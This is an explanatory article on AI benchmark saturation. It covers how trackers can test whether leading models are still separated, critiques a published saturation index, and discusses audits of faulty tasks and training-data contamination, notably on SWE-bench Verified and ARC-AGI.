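# Benchmark saturation in AI progress tracking, and the rules for capping and retiring saturated benchmarks

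## What benchmark saturation is and why trackers must act on it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. It becomes saturated when the best models all score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer separate them. A researcher who only wants to compare two models can switch to a harder test. Switching is more difficult for trackers, the organisations and indexes that combine benchmark results to chart AI progress over time, because dropping or replacing a benchmark changes the trend they publish. But if they keep a saturated benchmark, their chart will show almost no progress on it however much the models improve.

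The most common score is accuracy, the share of tasks that a model gets right. On ImageNet, a dataset of over 14 million images, accuracy is the share of test pictures that a program identifies correctly. Other scoring rules measure more than right answers. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on puzzles that people find easy, built its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, from small games without instructions. The score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with a person. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the rule squares the ratio of the person's actions to the model's, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns 1% for that level rather than 10%.

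A task that every model passes, or that every model fails, does not help distinguish between them. Suppose one model scores 98% on a benchmark of 200 tasks and another scores 99%. The first fails four tasks and the second fails two, so their results can differ on at most six tasks. Both models pass at least 194 of the same tasks, which therefore don't help compare them.

We can estimate the loss of sensitivity with a simple model in which all tasks are equally hard and the chance of passing, *p*, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as ability rises. A small step *d* in ability then raises the expected score by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. At 50% accuracy, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25; at 98% it is 0.0196, so the same improvement moves the score about a thirteenth as far. Chance variation in the score also shrinks near the top, but more slowly, so a benchmark on which models score 98% needs about 13 times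 as many tasks to detect a given improvement as one on which they score 50%. The same is true at 2%. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which makes the decline in sensitivity less regular, but it still occurs at both ends.

The ARC-AGI tests show that a benchmark can fail to separate models when their scores are near the top or bottom of its scale. In ARC Prize's published results table, ten entries score exactly 98.5% on the oldest test, ARC-AGI-1. They include Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which score 89.2% and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported scores of 0.37%, 0.26%, 0.25% and 0.00% for four leading models, which are too low to rank them with any confidence.

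### Saturation, stagnation and the ceiling

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could get. It is often below 100% because some answer keys are wrong or incomplete. CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research results, includes a question about the colour of a line that has different colours in two plots. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) explains that a correct answer could have been marked wrong if the graders had not decided to accept both colours. A scoring rule can also set a ceiling by design. On ARC-AGI-3, a model earns no bonus for using fewer actions than the human count, so the score does not show how many fewer it used.

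*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. This may happen because the models share a weakness or because the test is noisy or insensitive.

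The distinction matters because a stagnated benchmark can recover when a new kind of model arrives. ARC-AGI-3 was stagnated at its launch, but by early September 2026 its scores in ARC Prize's table ranged from under 1% to 99.95%. A tracker that had dropped the test in the spring because it did not separate the leading models would have lost one of the year's most informative series.

Saturation and stagnation are harder to tell apart than to define, because few benchmarks come with a good estimate of their ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model always sits at it, and their saturation index in effect measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other. They acknowledge that the index can be high even when scores are low. They find that nearly half of 60 widely used language benchmarks are saturated, but some of these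 may only have stagnated.

Human-level performance concerns how models compare with people, whereas saturation and stagnation concern how the leading models compare with one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that the best system on the Visual Question Answering Challenge, which poses questions about images, scored 84.3% against a human baseline of about 80%. That left almost 16 points for distinguishing better systems, minus whatever share of the answer key was wrong. Human scores also don't set the upper limit on a benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that two people who attempted the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, but between them solved every task.

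Human baselines also vary, even for a single benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 has two, and a model could beat one but not the other. The scoring rule that The Decoder described uses the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's September 2026 analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, uses the median among players who finished the level.

Older charts often use "saturated" to mean "past human level", which can mislead readers who take the word in its present sense. Douwe Kiela and colleagues at Contextual AI drew a well-known example in 2023. They rescaled each result *X* as (*X* − human) / |start − human|, where "start" is the best baseline score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every benchmark therefore starts at −1 and crosses 0 when a model matches people. If a test started at 50% and people score 90%, a model at 95% lands at 0.125. The ceiling's position on the chart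 varies by benchmark, so a benchmark whose line is above 0 may have a lot of useful range left or almost none.

### When saturation is good news

Saturation can mean that AI developers have succeeded. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark measured the ability it was meant to measure, models that score at its ceiling have mastered the task. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, goes further and argues that a benchmark is worth having even if models score 100% on the day it is released, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

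His colleague Tom Adamczewski had an example from MirrorCode, a benchmark he was building in which a model has to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. He meant it to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. The work still showed that models could rebuild a program originally written in about 16,000 lines of C. Adamczewski guesses that an unaided engineer would need several weeks to do that, though he calls this estimate extremely speculative.

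A ceiling score demonstrates mastery beyond the benchmark only to the extent that its tasks resemble other work. Burnham is confident that models with high scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, can answer similar questions elsewhere, but this does not mean they can do the work of a scientist. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games with fixed mechanics and definite goals. ARC Prize considers the near-perfect score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it a major milestone but does not call it proof of artificial general intelligence.

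Saturation gives a tracker evidence of AI progress only once, in the year models master the task. The flat line afterwards reflects the limits of the test, but a reader who sees it inside a larger index can easily mistake it for a slowdown.

### From ImageNet to GPQA

The problem predates chatbots. Models saturated GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks released in 2018, in less than a year, when saturation meant matching human performance. GLUE's creators and others released SuperGLUE in 2019 as a replacement meant to last longer, but Kiela and colleagues report that models saturated it even faster. Researchers responded with much harder benchmarks.

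The best system on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, had an accuracy of 91% in 2021, and a year later the record had risen by only 0.1 percentage points. Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index, found a similar plateau on most of the 50 or so benchmarks it examined for the 2023 edition. Progress was so slight that the Index team left some of them out of the report, an early case of a tracker retiring saturated benchmarks. Vanessa Parli, a member of the steering committee, said that most had reached a point, at 80–90% accuracy, where "we cannot do much better". Such a plateau may be a true ceiling or a pause, depending on whether the remaining errors come from the systems or the labels.

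In 2022, Simon Ott and colleagues published a survey of benchmark saturation. It described how scores flatten over time but gave no numerical test for deciding when a benchmark is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues set out to provide one four years later.

GPQA took longer to saturate than most benchmarks. Its creators wrote it in late 2023, before the current kind of reasoning model existed. Several experts reviewed each question, and specialists in one science tried the questions of another to confirm that outsiders found them hard. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, some mathematics benchmarks saturated at once. GPQA scores jumped too, but Burnham dates its saturation only to the winter of 2025, about two years after its creation. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" and declared obsolete the whole approach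 of using text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within hours. Designers can still make harder tests by giving up one of those features, for instance by posing problems that no human has solved, but such tests take more time and money to build.

### The pace in 2025 and 2026

A benchmark that stays useful for two years now seems long-lived. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, and François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on it that May. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. The benchmark was nearly useless in May 2025 because scores were close to the minimum, and about 18 months later it was nearly useless again because they were close to the maximum.

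ARC-AGI-3 took less than half as long, at least on one setup. The leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on what ARC Prize calls its standard setup, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% on an adapted setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, as the developer's own software would.

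OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as having saturated the benchmark. In the stricter sense this was premature, because a test can still be informative about other models when one reaches the ceiling. Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose entry in ARC Prize's table has the same date, scored 35%. Ten weeks later the description was much more accurate for the adapted setup. The scores below come from ARC Prize, except the standard-setup scores for models other than GPT-6 Astra, which come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

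| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize does not label the setup behind Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but a score that far above 81.2% cannot come from the standard one. The four models score within three points of one another on the adapted setup but are spread over 31 points on the standard setup, where a different model leads. A tracker could call ARC-AGI-3 saturated or informative in the same month, depending on which setup's scores it recorded.

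### What a tracker has to decide

Four trackers recur throughout the discussion of what to do about this:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together.
- The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking firm of that name, is a weighted average of scores on a chosen set of benchmarks, which the firm revises from time to time.
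- METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports time horizons: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time.
- The Stanford AI Index is a yearly report that charts, among much else, the best scores on individual benchmarks.

Trackers cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing. Suppose an index averages two benchmarks. Over a year, the best model's score stays at 98% on the first and climbs from 20% to 50% on the second. The index rises from 59 to 74, a gain of 15 points, which is half the gain on the benchmark that still works. If the tracker then drops the saturated benchmark without adjusting the index, the index falls from 74 to 50, although no model has become worse.

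A tracker that sees scores nearing the top of a benchmark therefore has a series of decisions to make, and the order matters, because a wrong answer early on spoils the later ones:

1. Does the benchmark still separate the leading models, once chance variation is taken into account?
2. Do the errors that remain belong to the models or to faulty tasks and answer keys? The answer fixes where the ceiling is.
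3. On what scale should the tracker plot scores near that ceiling, given that a move from 98% to 99% is one point of accuracy but half of all remaining errors?
4. Should it cap scores beyond some limit, and how should it report a result known only to lie past the limit?
5. When should it retire the benchmark, and should it retire the whole or only the tasks that every leading model passes?
6. How can it link the old benchmark to a harder successor so that the series continues without a false jump?
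7. How much of the trend it finally reports comes from the models, and how much from its own answers to the first six questions?

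## Testing whether a benchmark still separates the leading models

If one model scores three points higher than another, it may be better, or the benchmark may happen to contain more questions that suit it. To judge which is more likely, people tracking progress need to know how many questions the benchmark has and, ideally, which ones each model failed.

### How far scores move by chance

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the similar questions its makers could have written. The same model would have scored slightly differently on another sample, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation.

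For questions marked right or wrong, we can derive it from the score. Suppose a model would get a share *s* of the whole pool right. A right answer counts as 1, which is 1 − *s* above the average, and a wrong answer counts as 0, which is *s* below it. The average squared distance from the mean, called the variance, is *s*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *s*)*s*², which simplifies to *s*(1 − *s*). Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, and taking the square root returns us to the scale of the score:

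standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

On a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error is 0.975 percentage points for a model that scores 95% and 1.213 points for one that scores 92%. If the models' errors are independent, the variances of the two scores add, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.975² + 1.213²), or 1.56 points. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if equally good models would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which means it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Here that is 3.05 points, so the 3-point gap is not quite significant.

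The formula holds only if the questions are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about what it would be on a test with 1,000 independent questions.

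The formula becomes unreliable at the very top of the scale. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that answers all 500 questions correctly, although the model might well fail some of the next 500. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that offers a standard alternative, the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 99.2% to 100% for the same result.

### Comparing models question by question

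A comparison is more precise if both models answer the same questions and the tracker can see which ones each model failed. In the example above, the better model fails 25 questions and the other fails 40. If their failures were unrelated, the models would share only about two, so the better model alone would fail about 23 and the other alone about 38. In practice, models tend to fail the same questions. If they share 20 failures, the better model alone fails 5 questions and the other alone fails 20.

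The gap is 15 questions in both cases, but the evidence is much stronger in the second. If the models are equally good, each question that only one of them fails is like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 38 to 23 would occur about 7% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 20 to 5 only 0.4% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. The overlap reduces the standard error of the gap from 1.56 points to 0.99.

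Trackers often have only the overall scores. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question and found a rule of thumb for such cases. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. By this rule, the standard error of the gap in our example would be between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and the three-point gap would be significant after all.

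Scores also vary by chance because a language model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Wang finds that this typically adds more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions does. A tracker can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points to pass a significance test that compares only their overall scores. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4. A benchmark that looks saturated after one run per model may therefore still separate the models after ten runs each, at about ten times the cost.

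Another way to make a model's answers less random is to lower its temperature setting. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour that the benchmark is supposed to measure. It can also increase the variation between questions. For example, a model that gets one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time might then always get the first right and the second wrong.

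If each model answers each question once and the leading model fails five or fewer, even a perfect score from a new model would not be a statistically significant improvement. With five failures, the split is 5 to 0 in the new model's favor. Equally good models would produce a split that uneven one time in 16, which is above the 5% cut-off for significance. With six failures, the chance falls to one in 32, which is below the cut-off. Five failures correspond to a score of 99% on a benchmark of 500 questions but about 97% on HumanEval, which has fewer questions.

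The more models a tracker compares, the more gaps will look significant by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs, so Chandrahas applied a standard correction that sets a stricter threshold for significance. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, failed the corrected test but would have passed without the correction. Three is an upper limit, because Chandrahas had only overall scores, and question-by-question results might have separated some of those pairs.

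These calculations don't account for differences in how models were set up. Chandrahas notes that the source of the MMLU scores has no information on whether one team ran every model or some figures came from the developers. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the setup moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, far more than sampling noise could explain.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues designed their saturation index to work with published scores alone. For benchmarks scored by accuracy, a tracker can calculate it in four steps:

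1. Take the five highest scores on the benchmark and find the gap between the first and the fifth.
2. Replace the number of questions, *n*, with a smaller "effective" number, *n*^0.5, which is its square root. For 500 questions this is about 22.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap from the effective number, and divide the gap by it. The result is *R*.
4. Calculate the index as exp(−*R*²). It is 1 if the first and fifth models have the same score and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

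The paper divides the index into five bands. The last column below translates them into values of *R*.

| Saturation | Index | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | under 0.01 | over 2.15 |

Suppose the best model scores 95% on 500 questions and the fifth scores 92%. With the effective number of questions, the standard error of the gap is 7.4 points, *R* is 0.41 and the index is 0.85, which means high saturation. If only the exponent in the second step is changed, so that all 500 questions count, the standard error falls to 1.56 points, *R* rises to 1.93 and the index falls to 0.02, which means low saturation.

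In the paper, shrinking *n* is meant to keep the index from depending too strongly on the size of the test. There is a case for some reduction, since related questions carry less information than independent ones and adding questions doesn't average out differences in setup. But taking the square root is drastic. It would reduce DROP's 9,622 questions to 98, whereas Miller's grouping by passage implies about 1,000.

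Because of the square root, the bands also mean different things on tests of different sizes. A benchmark counts as highly saturated if the gap between the best and fifth models is below 1.9 ordinary standard errors on a test of 100 questions, 2.8 on one of 500 and 6.0 on one of 10,000, with the standard error calculated from the full number of questions. The threshold for a small test is close to the usual significance test, but a large test can count as highly saturated even when the best model is clearly better than the fifth.

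Akhtar and colleagues publish worked figures for five benchmarks, enough to recalculate the index with the full number of questions. The best scores marked "about" for the last three benchmarks are inferred from the published standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Best score | Gap to fifth model (points) | Published index | Index with full *n* | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
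| MATH-500 | 500 | 99.2% | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 79% | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | about 92% | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | about 91% | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | about 38% | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 | 8.7 |

Three of the five benchmarks are highly or very highly saturated on the published index. With the full *n*, only LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, stays in that range, and only barely. The paper also uses a cut-off of 1.96 to decide whether top models are statistically alike. With that cut-off and the effective number of questions, none of the five benchmarks separates its first model from its fifth, not even Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard expert-written questions, where the two are 11.4 points apart.

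Restoring the full *n* would not be enough to fix the index, because its bands would then be too strict. If five models were equally good and their errors independent, luck alone would usually put the first and fifth more than one standard error apart, and the index would reach the high band only about one time in 40. The significance test is too lenient because it compares the extremes of a group. With five equal models, the gap between first and fifth would exceed 1.96 standard errors about 29% of the time. A cut-off of about 2.7 reduces this to 5%. With that cut-off and the full *n*, LiveCodeBench, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam still separated their leading models, while MATH-500 and LiveBench did not.

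Of the two that failed, MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a best score of 99.2%, while LiveBench's best score was only 79%. The paper suggests that LiveBench has stagnated rather than saturated. Yet LiveBench has the higher index, because the formula takes the best observed score as the ceiling. For the same spread, the standard error also makes the index higher when scores are near 50%, where *s*(1 − *s*) is largest. On 500 questions, a spread from 92% to 95% gives an index of 0.85, but a spread from 48% to 51% gives 0.96. If all five models score 100%, the benchmark is as saturated as possible, but the index is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

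### How common saturation is, and what predicts it

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and met other criteria, such as having a usable public leaderboard. They then added some from the research literature to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. The final set had 60 benchmarks, all text-only. A team of 23 researchers recorded the top five scores for each, along with 14 properties such as its age, size and answer format.

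The index put 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the high or very high band, 14 of them in the very high band. This count depends on the square root in the formula, as the five worked examples show, and on the quality of the leaderboards. The team looked for reliable leaderboards, but says that many omit new models and that testing conditions vary between them. If the top five scores are old, they come from models that no longer lead.

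Such a snapshot can also go out of date quickly. The paper's five GPQA scores, from models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, range from 82.9% to 87.7%. Those models were no longer among the leading ones by May 2026, when Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated. The paper also names ARC-AGI as an expert-designed benchmark that had resisted saturation despite years of exposure, but leading models are now tied near the top of the ARC-AGI-1 scale.

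#### Age

Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The mean index was 0.51 for the newer group and 0.60 for the older one. The trend was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant. Even if all 60 benchmarks had fallen into these two age groups, the 11.6-point difference in saturation rates would have had a standard error of about 13 points.

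The selection rule may have hidden some of the effect. Benchmarks that developers had already abandoned as too easy were less likely to appear in five recent reports, so the old benchmarks in the sample may be unusually durable. The study also compares benchmarks of different ages at one moment rather than following each one over time, so it cannot show how long a typical benchmark lasts.

#### Test size

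Larger tests had lower saturation indices. In a regression that considered many properties together, age and test size had the most consistent associations with the index. Large tests do separate models better, but part of the association comes from the formula, which uses test size and would give larger tests a lower index even if scores were the same on tests of every size. With a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 92%, the index is 0.93 for a test of 100 questions and 0.48 for one of 10,000. Measuring the formula's contribution would require repeating the regression with an outcome that is not calculated from test size, such as the raw gap between the first and fifth models.

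#### Private test sets and open-ended answers

Many benchmark makers keep their questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, and in their conference slides they list the protective effect of private test sets as a myth. But only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support that claim. If half of those eight were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The study doesn't show that secrecy helps, but it could easily have missed a large benefit.

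The result for answer formats is better supported. The team expected multiple-choice and other closed formats to saturate faster, because a model can guess or eliminate options. It found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with closed formats and 31 with open-ended answers, and the two groups were similar in age. But with groups this small, only a difference of about 25 percentage points in the share of saturated benchmarks would be significant, so open-ended questions could still have a moderate advantage.

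#### Who wrote the questions

According to the paper's abstract, benchmarks written by experts resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones. The crowdsourced benchmarks were also older on average, which may explain some of the difference. Multilingual benchmarks were less often saturated than English-only ones, but age seems to explain most of that gap, since the multilingual benchmarks were 33 months old on average and the English-only ones 49.

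### Simpler rules

The simplest way to detect saturation is to set a fixed threshold, such as a top model score of 90% or 95%, above which a benchmark counts as saturated. This rule needs only one number, and anyone can check it. It also has an advantage over the index because it would never count a benchmark stuck at 79% as saturated.

Its main weakness is that it ignores the size of the test. If the leader scores 95% on a 100-question test, it has failed only five questions, and no later model can beat it by a significant margin on a single run. The same score on MMLU would leave about 700 failed questions, enough to distinguish several more generations of models if the answer key is sound. A tracker can avoid this problem by counting the leader's failures instead of using a percentage.

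The choice of threshold also affects which benchmarks count as saturated. In the table of five benchmarks, a 95% rule would mark only MATH-500 as saturated. A 90% rule would add LiveCodeBench and TruthfulQA, although both still separated the first model from the fifth. The 90% rule would also have missed MMLU in the comparison that Chandrahas reanalysed, where the top score was 89.9% and the test could not separate the best two models.

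When a threshold applies to the best model's score, a single strong model can trigger it too early, as GPT-6 Astra would have done on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. Applying the threshold to the fifth-best model would have prevented that. It would also bring the rule closer to the definition of saturation, which concerns the leading models as a group.

According to Stanford HAI, the 2023 Stanford AI Index instead checked whether the year's best result on each benchmark had beaten the previous year's, matched it or made no progress. This shows directly whether the top score is still rising. But a year without progress does not mean that the models are indistinguishable, because one may still hold a clear lead. A yearly check would also have been too slow for a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3.

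The full definition of saturation requires a tracker to test both separation and closeness to the ceiling. It can test separation by comparing the leading models question by question, or estimate it with Wang's rule of thumb if only overall scores are available. Either way, it should use the real number of questions, adjusted for related ones, and allow for the number of models compared. A threshold is enough to test closeness to the ceiling, as long as the tracker measures from the benchmark's true ceiling rather than from 100%. If 6% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94% and cannot reach a 95% threshold.

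## Checking whether the remaining errors belong to the models or to the test

Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions lower a benchmark's ceiling. Automatic tests in coding benchmarks also lower it when they require details that aren't in the instructions. If these flaws cause correct work to be marked wrong on a share *f* of the tasks, the ceiling is 1 − *f*, at least for a model that has never seen the answers.

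Models can exceed that ceiling through contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in their training data. A model that remembers which answer the key accepts can give it even when the key is wrong. A score is therefore a mixture:

score = (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *m*

Here *a* is the model's pass rate on sound tasks and *m* its pass rate on faulty ones. Suppose 16% of the tasks are faulty. A model that solves every sound task and no faulty ones scores 84%. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks and has memorised half of the faulty ones also scores about 84%. Scores can therefore level off because models have run out of sound tasks to solve, even if the models are still improving, and contamination can raise scores without any gain in ability by letting models pass faulty tasks from memory.

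Audits of older benchmarks found enough errors to affect how high scores should be read. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. That would put the ceiling at about 94%, so the record of 91% that year left about three points to gain rather than nine. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions, or about 900, contained errors. A model scoring 95% would fail only about 700 questions, so it would have to agree with the key on some flawed ones. Auditors can't always settle whether a question is sound. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a re-examined version of Humanity's Last Exam that sorts questions into verified, revised and uncertain, and the uncertain group makes the ceiling a range rather than a single number.

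### How to audit a benchmark

A tracker can estimate the ceiling in five steps:

1. Run strong models on every task, several times each, and collect the tasks they keep failing.
2. Check whether the test setup caused the failures, for instance because models ran out of time or memory.
3. Have several experts review each remaining task independently and decide whether a correct solution could fail.
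4. Count the faulty tasks and subtract their share of the whole benchmark from 100%.
5. Rescore the models on the sound tasks alone.

The second step can matter as much as the third. Models' scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded the software, environments and token limits it uses to run one coding benchmark, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under the standard rules. It scored 92.1% after the benchmark's maintainers fixed some tasks and Anthropic raised the time limit to four hours, about four times the original. More than half of the failures disappeared, but the extra time also made the benchmark easier.

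Expert judgement in the third step is more convincing when someone can demonstrate the fault. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. The two AI models that did the auditing had to run the tests and reproduce each error, for example by showing that the tests rejected a specific alternative fix. They found 1,091 tasks, or 48%, whose tests rejected a valid fix, and both models confirmed 963 of these. Deciding whether an alternative fix was reasonable still required judgement. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench that adds a separate verifier to run the reference solution and challenge the auditor's verdict.

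Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score is valuable because dividing a headline score by the ceiling gives the model's score on the sound tasks only if it passed no faulty ones.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the problem report and the code, and writes a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix solves the problem and breaks nothing else. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024, it published a screened set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

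Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first, but in the six months before February 2026 the best score went only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%) were faulty.

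In 49 of them, the tests required the fix to be written in one particular way. A task from the project pylint, for example, has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the problem report, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the report did not describe. One task from the mathematics library SymPy came from a change that solved three problems. The report describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven faulty tasks had other defects.

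If nobody can pass the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the ceiling is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best model fell 19.1 points short of 100%, and the faulty tasks could account for up to 16.4 of those points, or 86%.

The plateau may then have hidden rapid progress. If the leading models passed no faulty tasks, their score on the other 418 tasks rose from 89.6% to 96.8% in those six months, and their failures on them fell by more than two-thirds. The failure rate calculated from the published scores fell by only a quarter. An unnoticed ceiling therefore also flattens a trend plotted on a log-error scale.

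The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave it as a share of the whole benchmark, which would have put the maximum possible score near 41%, about half of what models were already scoring. A tracker can't extend the rate to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the audited tasks for being hard to pass, and faulty tasks are more common among those.

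### Evidence that models had seen the solutions

OpenAI first noticed contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem report did not explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

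Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. This comparison shows only how large the effect could be, since earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks. A model that scored 80.9% and passed 31 of the 82 faulty tasks would have solved 89.4% of the others, compared with 96.8% if it had passed none of the faulty ones.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. It gave GPT-5 the solution and 15 turns to draw out details, and another model judged how much the answers revealed. OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models reproduced specifics of some tasks or their solutions. Given little more than a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the exact code change. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from a fix word for word.

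These examples show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but OpenAI published no overall rate. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) cite a rate for an older model, StarCoder. Researchers searched its training data for duplicates, checked the matches by hand, and found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the data.

Training on a benchmark's answers doesn't necessarily raise a model's score. Anthropic found that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts in scientific papers, appeared in its training data. It then rewrote 100 items to change the correct answer but keep the difficulty about the same, for instance by asking for the second-lowest value instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and two competing models scored higher on the new versions than on the originals, so memorised answers had probably helped little. Anthropic could not run this check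 on MMMU-Pro, another test with images, because too few of its questions had natural variants, so it left that benchmark's results out of its report.

### Scores above the estimated ceiling

In April 2026, two months after OpenAI's audit, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Mythos Preview, and in June it reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Even if Mythos Preview solved all 418 tasks outside the faulty group, it must have passed at least about 52 of the 82 faulty ones. For Mythos 5, the minimum is about 60.

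Memory is one explanation. Another is that stronger models are better at guessing what a project's maintainers would have done, or know the project's later history, as in the Django example. The reviewers may also have been too strict. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so models could have passed some of them legitimately.

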